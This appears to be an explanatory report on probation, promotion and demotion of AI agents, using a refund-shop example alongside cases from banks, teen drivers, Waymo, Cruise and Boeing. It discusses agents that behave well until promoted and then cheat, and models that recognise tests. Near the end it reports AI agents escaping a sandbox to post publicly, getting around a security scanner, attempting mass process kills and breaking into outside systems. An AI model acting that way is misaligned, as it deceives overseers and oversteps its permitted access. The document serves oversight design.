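A company that buys an agent doesn't fully control how quickly the agent's permissions widen. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 at first let Claude only search and read a company's email, calendar and files. In July 2026 Anthropic added the ability to send email and change files, but two kinds of administrator have to agree before employees can use these features. Claude still can't post in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. AWS's scheme similarly separates reading from writing.

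Other steps are too short to produce much evidence. Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work, to Max subscribers on 12 January 2026 and to Pro subscribers four days later. In four days a company can find crashes and overloaded servers, but it is unlikely to find a mistake that takes a month to show up. Cowork became generally available in April, which left more time to find problems.

Suppliers can also withdraw a model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and described it as safe for general use. Three days later it suspended access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and it restored access to both on 1 July. A shop that had moved its agent to Fable 5 on launch day would have had to find another model within days.

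The shop should therefore keep an older model ready, with its own record and refund limit. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed already run old models alongside new ones, because an upgrade can break an agent built around the old model's behaviour.

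## Does behaviour change once probation ends?

A shop that promotes its agent relies on the agent's earlier record to predict how it will behave afterwards. That prediction can be wrong because the promotion removes some of the supervision under which the agent earned the record. For people, promotion often removes the threat of dismissal too, and there is good evidence that some of them change their behaviour in response. There is much less evidence about AI agents.

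### Absence at an Italian bank

Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The effect of employment protection on worker effort*, followed 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for office jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. For the first 12 weeks, the bank could dismiss them at will. After that, it needed a reason that would satisfy a judge. If a judge rejected the reason, the bank had to take the employee back and pay the lost wages.

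*Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004), an earlier account, reports that the new staff missed 0.68% of their working time through illness during probation and 1.50% over the following 40 weeks. The average employee was absent for about three days in those 40 weeks. At the probation rate, it would have been less than one and a half. The rise was especially large among men.

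Absence jumped when the protection began. Ichino and Riphahn point out that it would have risen smoothly if new employees had instead been gradually learning how much absence their colleagues consider normal, or losing interest in impressing the boss. The jump remained after the researchers adjusted for the season and for differences between branches. It also can't be due to bad employees replacing good ones, since the same 858 people appear in both periods.

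Absence is only one sign of effort, though, and the study doesn't show whether the employees also worked less carefully after probation. Some may have gone to work ill during probation, in which case staying at home later was probably better for everyone.

Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, found a similar jump in absence among German white-collar and public-sector employees after six months, when protection against dismissal begins. Their data were cruder because the survey didn't show when in the year people were absent, so they had to infer the timing from the month each person started work.

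### Teenagers without a parent in the car

Pnina Gershon and colleagues (2018) put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 American teenagers and recorded them before and after they got a licence to drive alone. While the teenagers had learner's permits, their rates of crashes and near-crashes were similar to those of 131 experienced adults, according to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the study. In the first three months with a licence, the rate was eight times what it had been in the last three months with a permit, according to FenderBender's *Teen Crash Risk Highest During First Three Months After License* (2018). Risky driving, such as hard braking and fast turns, rose fourfold.

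These results measure the effect of losing supervision, whereas the bank study measures the effect of a weaker incentive. The teenagers no longer had an adult in the passenger seat, though they could still lose their licences and the cameras were still running. The bank's employees still worked in a branch with a manager, but the manager could no longer easily dismiss them.

That adult may have both discouraged the teenager from showing off and warned of hazards the teenager hadn't seen, such as a cyclist. If parents' warnings had prevented seven out of every eight dangerous moments, the rate would rise eightfold on the first day of driving alone, even if the teenager drove as before. Warnings are a harder way to explain the fourfold rise in risky driving, because a parent can't do much about a fast turn except discourage the next one. That rise suggests that the teenagers did drive differently,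 though some of the difference may come from busier roads or later hours.

Gershon also says in NICHD's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* that teenage learner drivers cannot learn some skills until they drive on their own. A new driver who has always had a parent to spot hazards may never have needed to look for them.

For the refund shop, too, losing the reviewer can do harm even if the agent behaves as before, because the mistakes that employees used to catch will now reach customers. The shop can predict how many more will get through if it has counted the mistakes in the agent's drafts, but not if it has counted only customer complaints.

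### Why a cheat would wait

Economists have studied a more worrying case, in which someone behaves well during probation in order to cheat afterwards. Suppose a dishonest agent can gain *g* by cheating now, or behave well for *T* weeks, win a promotion and gain a larger amount *G*. It can cheat only once, because the shop then removes it. If a gain loses a share *d* of its value with each week of waiting, the agent will wait when

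(1 − *d*)ᵀ × *G* > *g*.

If the agent discounts by 5% a week, probation lasts 12 weeks and *G* is ten times *g*, waiting is worth 0.95¹² × 10*g*, or about 5.4*g*, so the agent waits. It would still wait if its chance of promotion were only one in four.

Probation screens for incompetence better than for intent, because an incompetent agent can't hold back its mistakes until probation ends. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong has a 0.001% chance of completing 1,200 without a mistake, while a dishonest agent that is good at the job can complete them all. Suppose that of 100 agents, 89 are good, ten are incompetent and one is dishonest but behaves well during probation. Probation removes the ten incompetent agents. A shop that picks from the remaining 90 gets a better agent on average, but its chance of picking the dishonest one rises slightly, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 90.

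Work by the economist Joel Watson suggests a way to make waiting less attractive. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. They jointly set the stakes, starting low and raising them as the relationship continues, and each can cooperate or betray the other at any time. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that under the best such arrangements, good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however suspicious they were at first. A Grantome summary of a research grant on the same idea gives the example of arms treaties. Countries usually reduce their weapons in phases, because a country that disarmed all at once would face disaster if the other side cheated.

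Whether probation separates good partners from bad ones depends on how fast the stakes grow. A bad partner cheats early if the larger prize is too far away to be worth waiting for. The table applies this to an agent that would steal one payment at the current limit, which starts at $50.

| Value lost per week of waiting | Value of a tenfold gain after 12 weeks | Highest limit after 12 weeks that isn't worth waiting for | Weeks before a $500 limit isn't worth waiting for |
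|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9*g* | $56 | 230 |
| 5% | 5.4*g* | $92 | 45 |
| 10% | 2.8*g* | $177 | 22 |

If the agent discounts by 5% a week, the shop would have to take almost a year to reach $500. Splitting the increase into smaller steps doesn't shorten that time, because it depends on the overall rate of growth. If the agent discounts by only 1% a week, the shop would need more than four years, and few shops would wait that long. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson find a similar condition for a two-round game. To encourage cooperation, the stakes should be larger in the second round than in the first, but not too much larger.

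The shop may not want a cheat to reveal itself. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* (2021) analyses an employer who hires an agent whose aims probably conflict with the employer's. The agent works honestly in the early rounds to protect its reputation, which benefits the employer. In this model too, the employer does best to start small and raise the stakes gradually, but the purpose is to make the good behaviour last. Good behaviour may be all the shop needs if it never intends to go above $50, but if it plans to give the agent access to its bank account, it needs to know why the agent has behaved well.

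### How far this applies to AI models

To wait as the formula describes, an agent must have a goal, expect promotion to help it reach that goal, and be able to tell when it has been promoted. Nobody has shown that a refund agent would meet all three conditions. But developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, reported in 2025 and 2026 that their models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. The OpenAI model that Williams and colleagues studied could tell conventional tests from real conversations almost perfectly.

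Probation avoids part of this problem because the customers are real, so their messages don't reveal that the agent is being tested. But the agent can still tell from its surroundings which stage it is in. It may read in its instructions that an employee will check each refund, or get a message from the payment tool that a payment is awaiting approval. AWS's gateway hides forbidden tools, which is good for security, but when new tools appear, the agent can tell that it has moved up a tier.

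An agent's behaviour can change after probation even if the agent doesn't know its stage. Suppose a flaw in its training makes it behave badly whenever a claim exceeds $400. While its limit is $50, it can't pay such a claim, so its record will be clean even though it hasn't planned or waited for anything. A fixed model with no memory could have this flaw as easily as one that tracks how many weeks have passed.

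There is a good case for worrying less about agents that behave well only until they are promoted. Most reported failures of working agents so far look like errors, such as misreading an instruction, using the wrong tool or taking a shortcut to finish a task. These errors don't depend on a promotion, so they will usually appear during probation if the agent handles enough of the right cases. A shop that spent its whole testing budget looking for deliberate deception would probably lose more money to ordinary errors, such as an agent mishandling gift cards.

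The weakness of this argument is that a waiting agent produces no failures until it stops waiting, so a lack of such cases is less reassuring than a lack of ordinary errors would be. Even a very long clean record does little to rule out strategic behaviour, though it isn't a reason for suspicion either. The shop therefore needs some protection that doesn't depend on the record.

The waiting argument applies more directly to the people who deal with the agent. A fraudster who discovers a story that always persuades the agent to pay can use it now for $50 or save it until the limit is $500. The fraudster wants the larger payment and may read about the new limit on the shop's website. Waiting is risky because the shop may fix the weakness first, but a probation without fraud still doesn't show that nobody has found a weakness.

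### Looking for a jump

The shop can use the bank study's method on its own agent. Auditors would check a random sample of refunds every week, in the same way before and after the promotion, and track the agent's error rate. A jump in the week of the promotion would suggest that the agent, or the people who write to it, had reacted, while a slow rise would suggest another cause, such as a change in the kinds of claims customers send.

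To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, the shop would need to audit about 2,300 refunds from before the promotion and as many from after it. If it checked one refund in ten, a shop with 10,000 refunds a day could collect each sample in a few days, but one with 100 a day would need almost eight months per sample.

A quicker method is to vary whether the agent believes its payments are checked. While the gateway still holds every payment for an employee to check, the shop could tell the agent in a random half of cases that its payments go straight to the customer. If it makes more mistakes in those cases, it works differently when it thinks nobody is checking. The shop would have this result before the promotion, when it is most useful. But an agent that realised its payments were still being checked would show no difference, so finding none would be only mildly reassuring.

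### Keeping the checks after promotion

The abrupt change in the teenagers' risk led Bruce Simons-Morton, one of Gershon's co-authors, to suggest that they might benefit from a more gradual decrease in adult supervision, according to eDriving. Instead of going from checking every refund to checking none, the shop could easily check half, then a fifth, then a twentieth, and stay there. Employees would then see any increase in mistakes while they are still catching many of them.

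Someone also has to act on the results. The review *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents* describes an experiment with a device that warned teenagers when they drove dangerously. The device worked better when the teenagers' families also received weekly reports and could see their scores.

The checks should be unannounced, and the agent should not be able to tell which refunds they cover. They can include planted claims as well as real ones. Random checks are good at catching repeated cheating but will usually miss a single theft. If employees check 5% of payments before they go out, an agent that tries to steal once has a 95% chance of escaping, while one that tries 50 times has an 8% chance of escaping every check.

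A 5% check also won't deter the agent much, even if it cares about keeping its position. On average, the agent gains by cheating unless it values the position at more than 19 times what it could steal. An employee may well value a job that highly when the theft would be only a few hundred dollars, but an agent has no career to lose. A person should therefore approve every payment that the shop could not afford to lose.

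Raising the limit in small steps is still worthwhile, although it can't expose a patient cheat in a reasonable time. If the agent behaves worse after each promotion, or if fraudsters have been waiting for one, the shop will find out when the limit is $100 instead of $500. The final limit matters more against an agent that waits for the top stage before cheating. A gateway that never lets the agent pay more than $500 per refund or $5,000 per day restricts a dishonest agent as much as a careless one.

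## What should trigger demotion, and how fast should it act?

Checking an agent's work after a promotion helps only if the organization has decided in advance which results will make the agent lose its new permissions. Otherwise, a manager who likes the agent can explain away one bad week after another. Some triggers should demote the agent within seconds, without anyone's approval, while others need a person to review the evidence first.

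### Five kinds of trigger

An agent can stop deserving its permissions without making a mistake, so counting mistakes isn't enough.

| Trigger | Example at the refund shop | Automatic response | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grave event | The agent emails a customer's address to a stranger | Block that kind of action at once | What caused it, and what else the same fault could affect |
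| A rising failure rate | Mistakes rise from 0.5% to 2% of refunds | Lower the refund limit by one stage | Whether the rise is real or due to chance |
| Drift in inputs or behaviour | A new type of gift card appears | Send the unfamiliar claims to employees | Whether the agent's old record still applies |
| A change to the system | The supplier replaces the model | Start the new version at an earlier stage | How much of the old record to count |
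| A failed safeguard | The payment log stops recording | Stop the payments that depend on it | When the safeguard is working again |

*The Digital Apprentice* and AWS both make demotion automatic when quality or safety drops, which covers the second trigger and part of the first.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari, makes a useful distinction for drift and system changes between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies. A test of version 17 of an agent remains valid after version 18 replaces it, but it may be a poor guide to version 18. Evidence can also stop applying because conditions around the agent change. If a company tested its trading agent in calm markets, a market crash can justify a lower trading limit even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

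Drift is the hardest trigger to automate because unusual behaviour is often fine. Shajari warns that a single anomaly doesn't prove a failure, since an agent may have a good reason to change its decision. The design lets one severe observation justify intervention, while mild ones may have to recur first.

Demotion triggers based on failures should generally use the failure rate instead of the total. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A trigger based on the total would have demoted a fleet that was getting safer. A cap on fleet size is a better way to limit the total.

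### A running-sum alarm

To detect a rising failure rate, the shop can adapt the sequential test it used for promotion. The CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running score. With the same good agent (0.5% of refunds wrong) and bad agent (2% wrong) as before, the steps are the logarithms of Wald's multipliers. Each mistake adds 1.386 and each correct refund subtracts 0.0152:

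*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ), where *x*ₙ is 1.386 or −0.0152.

The alarm goes off when *S* reaches 3.5.

If the sum starts at zero, one mistake raises it to 1.386, and 92 correct refunds bring it back to zero. Two mistakes in a row raise it to 2.77, which is below the alarm threshold of 3.5. Three mistakes add 4.158, so they set off the alarm if there are no more than 43 correct refunds between the first and the third.

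The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of correct refunds can't build up a margin for later mistakes. Without that floor, 1,000 correct refunds would take the sum to −15.2, and the agent could then make 13 mistakes in a row without setting off the alarm.

| True failure rate | Average refunds before the alarm | Time at 100 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,700 | 8 weeks |
| 1% | 900 | 9 days |
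| 2% | 235 | Just over 2 days |
| 5% | 67 | Less than a day |

These times assume that the shop learns of each mistake immediately. If it audits only one refund in 20, the agent will pay about 4,700 refunds before the auditors have checked 235. At a 2% failure rate, about 94 of those 4,700 refunds will be wrong.

### False alarms

The first row of the table describes a good agent, so every alarm in it is false. At 100 refunds a day, the shop would get about six false alarms a year. If the agent deteriorates once a year, about six out of seven alarms will be false.

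At 10,000 refunds a day, the same settings would produce nearly two false alarms daily, and employees would soon ignore them. Raising the alarm level by 2.3 makes false alarms about ten times rarer but delays detection of a 2% failure rate by about 180 refunds. If the larger shop set the level at 8.1, it would again have one false alarm every eight weeks and would still notice the problem after about 600 refunds, or an hour and a half of business.

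Most alarms will be false, so this one should trigger a mild demotion that the shop can easily reverse, such as returning the limit from $500 to $50. An employee should then read the claims that set off the alarm, because the formula treats three wrong payments from the same delayed shipment as independent mistakes when they may have a single cause.

### Why demotion should be faster than promotion

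Part of the reason is that one mistake cancels out about 91 correct refunds, as it does in the promotion test. Three mistakes within 46 refunds can therefore justify a demotion, while the promotion needed at least 191 refunds.

The consequences differ too. If five claims a day fall between $50 and $500, wrongly demoting a good agent means staff spend perhaps an hour a day checking claims until someone reverses the decision, while leaving a bad agent in place can cost the shop money it never recovers.

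The shop also needs hysteresis to keep an agent from repeatedly losing and regaining the $500 limit. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong sets off the alarm about every 900 refunds, and the sum takes 231 correct refunds to fall from the alarm level to zero. If the shop restored the $500 limit as soon as the sum reached zero, such an agent could switch between the two limits all year. AWS's five-point gap between promotion and demotion also guards against repeated switching.

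The best argument against quick demotion is that it discourages people from reporting mistakes. A shop employee who needs the agent's help to finish work on time may quietly correct a wrong refund instead of recording it. The shop should therefore base demotion decisions on random audits rather than on employees' reports.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker reacts to a simple limit, usually faster than a person could. In software, it sits between a program and a service the program calls. While the breaker is closed, requests go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit. After a set number of failures, it opens and rejects every request immediately. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

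This works well when the shop's payment service is overloaded. The agent stops sending payments for ten minutes, then tries one. But the half-open state only helps if the fault can clear up by itself. If the agent misunderstands the refund policy, it will still misunderstand it ten minutes later, so a timer shouldn't restore its permissions.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers mainly to give people time to think. In March 2020, US exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on four different days after the S&P 500 index had fallen 7%. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that paused trading when an index of large companies fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the breaker, apparently because traders had rushed to sell before the next halt. Fraudsters can also exploit a limit at the refund shop by spacing out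 false claims if they know that the alarm goes off only after several mistakes close together.

Claude Code also has a circuit breaker, which returns it to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The limit of three catches an agent that is stuck, and the limit of 20 catches one that keeps trying forbidden actions between harmless ones. Ordinary errors by the automatic check should seldom trigger either limit. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of routine actions, as in Anthropic's earlier test, 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 actions.

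However, this breaker counts every block equally, whether the command was harmless or destructive. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran. A single near miss that serious should probably halt the session until someone has looked at it.

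Returning to manual approval may also weaken oversight just when something seems wrong, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check did. Users may pay more attention after three blocks in a row, but the experiment did not test that. Keeping the automatic check running and also requiring the user's approval would be safer.

### Payments approved before the demotion

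Suppose the agent approves a $400 refund at 11:55 p.m. for payment at midnight, and the shop cuts the agent's limit to $50 at 11:58. A payment system that checks only whether the refund was approved will still send the $400.

Shajari's design prevents this by numbering each state of an agent's authority. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under state 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates state 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the gateway compares the numbers and rejects the order. The agent may apply again, but the order must pass every check under state 42.

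The number changes whenever the agent's authority widens or narrows, so the gateway would also refuse a $20 refund that the agent is still allowed to make. The shop should recheck such payments automatically so that customers don't wait needlessly. A separate, optional version number covers changes to a single action, such as when a manager withdraws approval for one payment without changing the agent's limit.

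Shajari tested this design only in prepared scenarios in one trading set-up, where a local gateway stopped outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests do not establish that the method works across several companies' systems. A demotion could also arrive after the gateway's check but before the payment. To close that gap, the payment system must check the number as it commits the money, which Shajari specifies but did not test. The gateway can refuse an order only if somebody has noticed the problem and changed the agent's authority.

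Half-finished tasks need a different rule. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, blocking its next step may lead an employee to pay the customer again. The shop should let the agent finish harmless record-keeping, or give employees a list of its unfinished tasks.

### What the system falls back to

When an agent is demoted, its work has to go somewhere safe. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a day and an employee needs five minutes for each. Employees could take over all of them only if the shop had 104 people working eight-hour shifts, and it has probably let most of them go. If the shop instead lowers the agent's limit to $50, and only 5% of claims exceed that, about five people can handle the rest. Lowering the limit is thus much easier than switching the agent off, and the shop should keep at least enough trained staff to do it.

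If a company has to switch off its refund agent, it could restore an older version at that version's limit, or tell customers that refunds will take a week. Most customers can wait that long for a refund. People who depend on an agent to renew a prescription may not be able to wait, so a pharmacy would need staff on call before it gave an agent that job.

Stopping a car can itself be dangerous. Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, and a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash or block an ambulance. On a freeway, leaving at the next exit is usually safer, but even that can take too long. CBS News reported that in May 2026 a Waymo drove two passengers through a freeway construction zone, with police in pursuit, before it pulled off into a residential neighbourhood.

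During an emergency in California, local officials can close an area electronically. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave the area rather than stop in it, according to the California DMV. The right fallback depends on where the car is, so the company has to plan it before the demotion.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were failing to stop. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

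Waymo said it had updated the software in all the affected cars by November 2025. In December it announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, which consisted of that software update, so the cars kept driving. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to go further after the incident with the student and not operate while children travel to and from school, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian report.

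That would have been a demotion by time of day. The argument against it is that those hours are busy, so many passengers would instead have ridden with human drivers, who have more injury crashes than Waymo's cars and sometimes pass school buses too. A ban on streets near bus stops would have kept more of the service running.

But Waymo's good average doesn't show that its cars are safe around school buses, and nobody yet knew whether the update had worked. The district's request, or the narrower version of it, was therefore reasonable until Waymo could show that the update had worked. Later events support the district. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault in 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating separately, according to Engadget's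 *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is real evidence, because if citations had continued at even one a month, the chance of none in about five months of term would be below 1%. But it depends on police and schools watching as closely as before, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

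NHTSA is also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child who had come out from behind a parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked hard, and the child had minor injuries. The crash may be unrelated to the school-bus fault, so it needs its own review rather than just being added to a count of incidents near schools.

Waymo handled its freeway problems more cautiously, withdrawing the cars while it worked on a fix, but it did not do so immediately. Its safety committee began reviewing an 11 April incident on 20 April, according to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* (2026), and freeway rides stopped in May. A rule that suspended freeway driving after any entry into an active work zone would have stopped the rides weeks earlier, but it would also have caused some unnecessary suspensions.

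### California's powers to restrict or revoke permits

The California DMV suspended Cruise's whole permit in 2023. Its 2026 rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, give it lesser options. It can limit how many cars a company runs and the hours, areas, road types and weather in which they run. It can also order the company to put a test driver or support worker back in the car. The DMV could therefore order a restriction like the one that Austin's schools had to request.

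| | With notice | Immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds include | Lapsed insurance, misleading information, unreasonable risk | Imminent hazard, undisclosed functions, an open federal recall of the driving system |
| Notice | 30 days | None |
| Deadline to request a hearing | 10 days, for a hearing before the order takes effect | 5 days |
| Effect of a hearing | The DMV must delay the order if it hasn't decided in time | The order stays in force; the hearing follows within 21 days of the request |

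The DMV used the immediate route when it barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026. Acting first and holding the hearing later makes sense when construction workers are in danger, and the 21-day limit protects a company from a long wait if the DMV is wrong. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". This lets the DMV respond to problems nobody foresaw, but a company can't know in advance what will make it lose its permit.

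Restricting only freeways works if the fault occurs only on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that Waymo has since filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and another for intersections where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision involving an officer who was directing traffic. Such a collision can happen on any street, so the freeway ban would not prevent it. Waymo has released an update for the intersection fault but is still working on the one for freeways.

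The recall ground may also make companies slower to report defects, because a voluntary report gives the DMV a reason to suspend the affected cars. The DMV can reduce that risk by using the power sparingly when a company reports early and restricts its own cars.

The rules also don't require a company to apply again before it enlarges its fleet or installs a new version of its driving software, and a version change is a trigger that matters for any software. The seven changes that do require a new application include adding a type of road, extending operating hours and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph.

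## How is trust restored after a failure?

Suppose the refund agent has paid 60 customers twice, and the shop has cut the agent's limit from $500 to $50. How employees feel about the agent is a poor guide to when the shop should restore the higher limit, because employees may avoid the agent long after the fault is fixed, or trust it again after a polite apology while the fault remains.

### Feelings and evidence

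In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Otherwise, people rely on the system for work it can't do or give up useful help. Trust should also be specific to each task. An employee who correctly thinks the agent is 90% reliable on average may still trust it too much with gift cards and too little with lost parcels.

A visible mistake can push trust too low. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people predict outcomes such as business students' performance. Participants could stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. On the student task, people's forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the person.

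Trust can also survive a failure that should have damaged it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The refund shop's employees might likewise go back to a faulty agent during the Christmas rush because they need the help.

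### What an apology can repair

In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette and colleagues tested apologies, promises and extra reasons for trust on 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. Each worked when the robot offered it while next asking to be followed, but not right after the mistake, even though the timing doesn't affect whether the robot can find the exit.

Apologies and explanations are less likely to restore trust after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and then apologised, explained, promised to improve or denied the mistake. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial was the least effective. Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review of similar research found mixed results, so the shop can't rely on any particular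 wording to work.

If an apology restores employees' trust but nobody has fixed the fault, the shop is worse off. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 refund drafts are wrong, and wary employees check half of the drafts and catch every mistake in those. About 25 bad refunds get through. If an apology persuades them to check only a fifth, about 40 get through.

An agent's explanation of its failure is more useful if it helps employees decide what to check. If the agent says "I paid twice because the payment service timed out", employees know to look at timeouts, though an engineer should first confirm the explanation from the logs.

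### Cruise and the video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met officials from California's DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video.

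On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, effective immediately. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that the company's conduct made testing an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, but it soon stopped all driverless operations in the United States and then stopped supervised driving too.

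Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met the regulators. Staff had planned to show the video without describing the dragging themselves, but a bad internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing all of it. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other things.

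Cruise had changed the software in 950 cars within about five weeks of the crash, but regaining permissions took far longer. In spring 2024, employees began driving the cars by hand in Phoenix, and supervised automated driving followed. Cruise was still working to resume driverless service that December when General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its robotaxis. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition.

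### Why withholding information cost so much

A driving fault casts doubt on how a car behaves in certain situations, but if the company withholds information, everything it has reported is in doubt. Suppose a regulator wants to rule out a 1% failure rate and receives a record of 299 trips with no reported failures. If the company reports every failure, a system that fails on 1% of trips has a 5% chance of producing that record. The chance rises to 22% if the company hides half its failures, and to 74% if it hides nine in ten, which makes the record almost worthless as evidence.

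The DMV's treatment of Cruise fits this explanation. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. In October, after a second crash, it took away all of Cruise's driverless permissions. The comparison is imperfect because the second crash caused worse injuries and the DMV also thought the cars unsafe. GM might also have left anyway because of high costs. Still, a software update that fixed the pull-over manoeuvre could not show regulators that Cruise would tell them about the next crash.

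Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false crash report. Penalties from the prosecutors, the federal safety regulator and California's utilities commission totaled about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the cost of keeping its cars off the road for a year.

Research on people suggests why companies are tempted to say little. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked participants to judge a job candidate accused of filing a false tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was of dishonesty. If evidence of guilt emerged later, however, participants trusted candidates who had apologised more than those who had denied it. Such evidence is likely to emerge when a company's cars record everything.

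### Boeing's alternating weeks

A new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate, and the FAA used to let Boeing's staff issue many of these certificates. In 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA took back this authority for the MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the design and the FAA had approved new pilot training. But for almost five more years, the FAA issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself instead of letting Boeing do it. In January 2024, a panel with missing bolts blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, which raised new doubts about how Boeing built its aircraft. The FAA had good reason to restore permission to fly the MAX before restoring Boeing's permission to certify each one, because an aircraft with a safe design can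 still be assembled incorrectly.

In September 2025 the FAA gave Boeing back part of the authority. Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates for the two models in alternating weeks. The agency said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality, and that the arrangement would give its inspectors more time to watch the aircraft being built.

Alternation also lets inspectors compare the faults they find in each side's aircraft. But the comparison could be misleading if Boeing knew whose week it was and delayed a troublesome aircraft until the following Monday. Random assignment would avoid this problem, and the refund shop could use it for its $500 claims.

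### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI restored its long-running agent model much sooner. The model had been told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, it got around a security scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI found that its models followed instructions less well as tasks grew longer, and trained the model to remember its instructions. It also added a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause it.

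Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. This included a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so it looks more serious when judged by what it attempted than by the damage it did.

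OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It didn't say how many tasks the model had completed, so we can't use the zero-failure bound to estimate a failure rate.

### The training pauses

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to a much wider withdrawal of permissions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had gained internet access during cyber-security evaluations and broken into outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could resume. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, on its latest models intended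 for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer.

Reviewing each kind of work separately lets safe work restart early, but it takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Under the new rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

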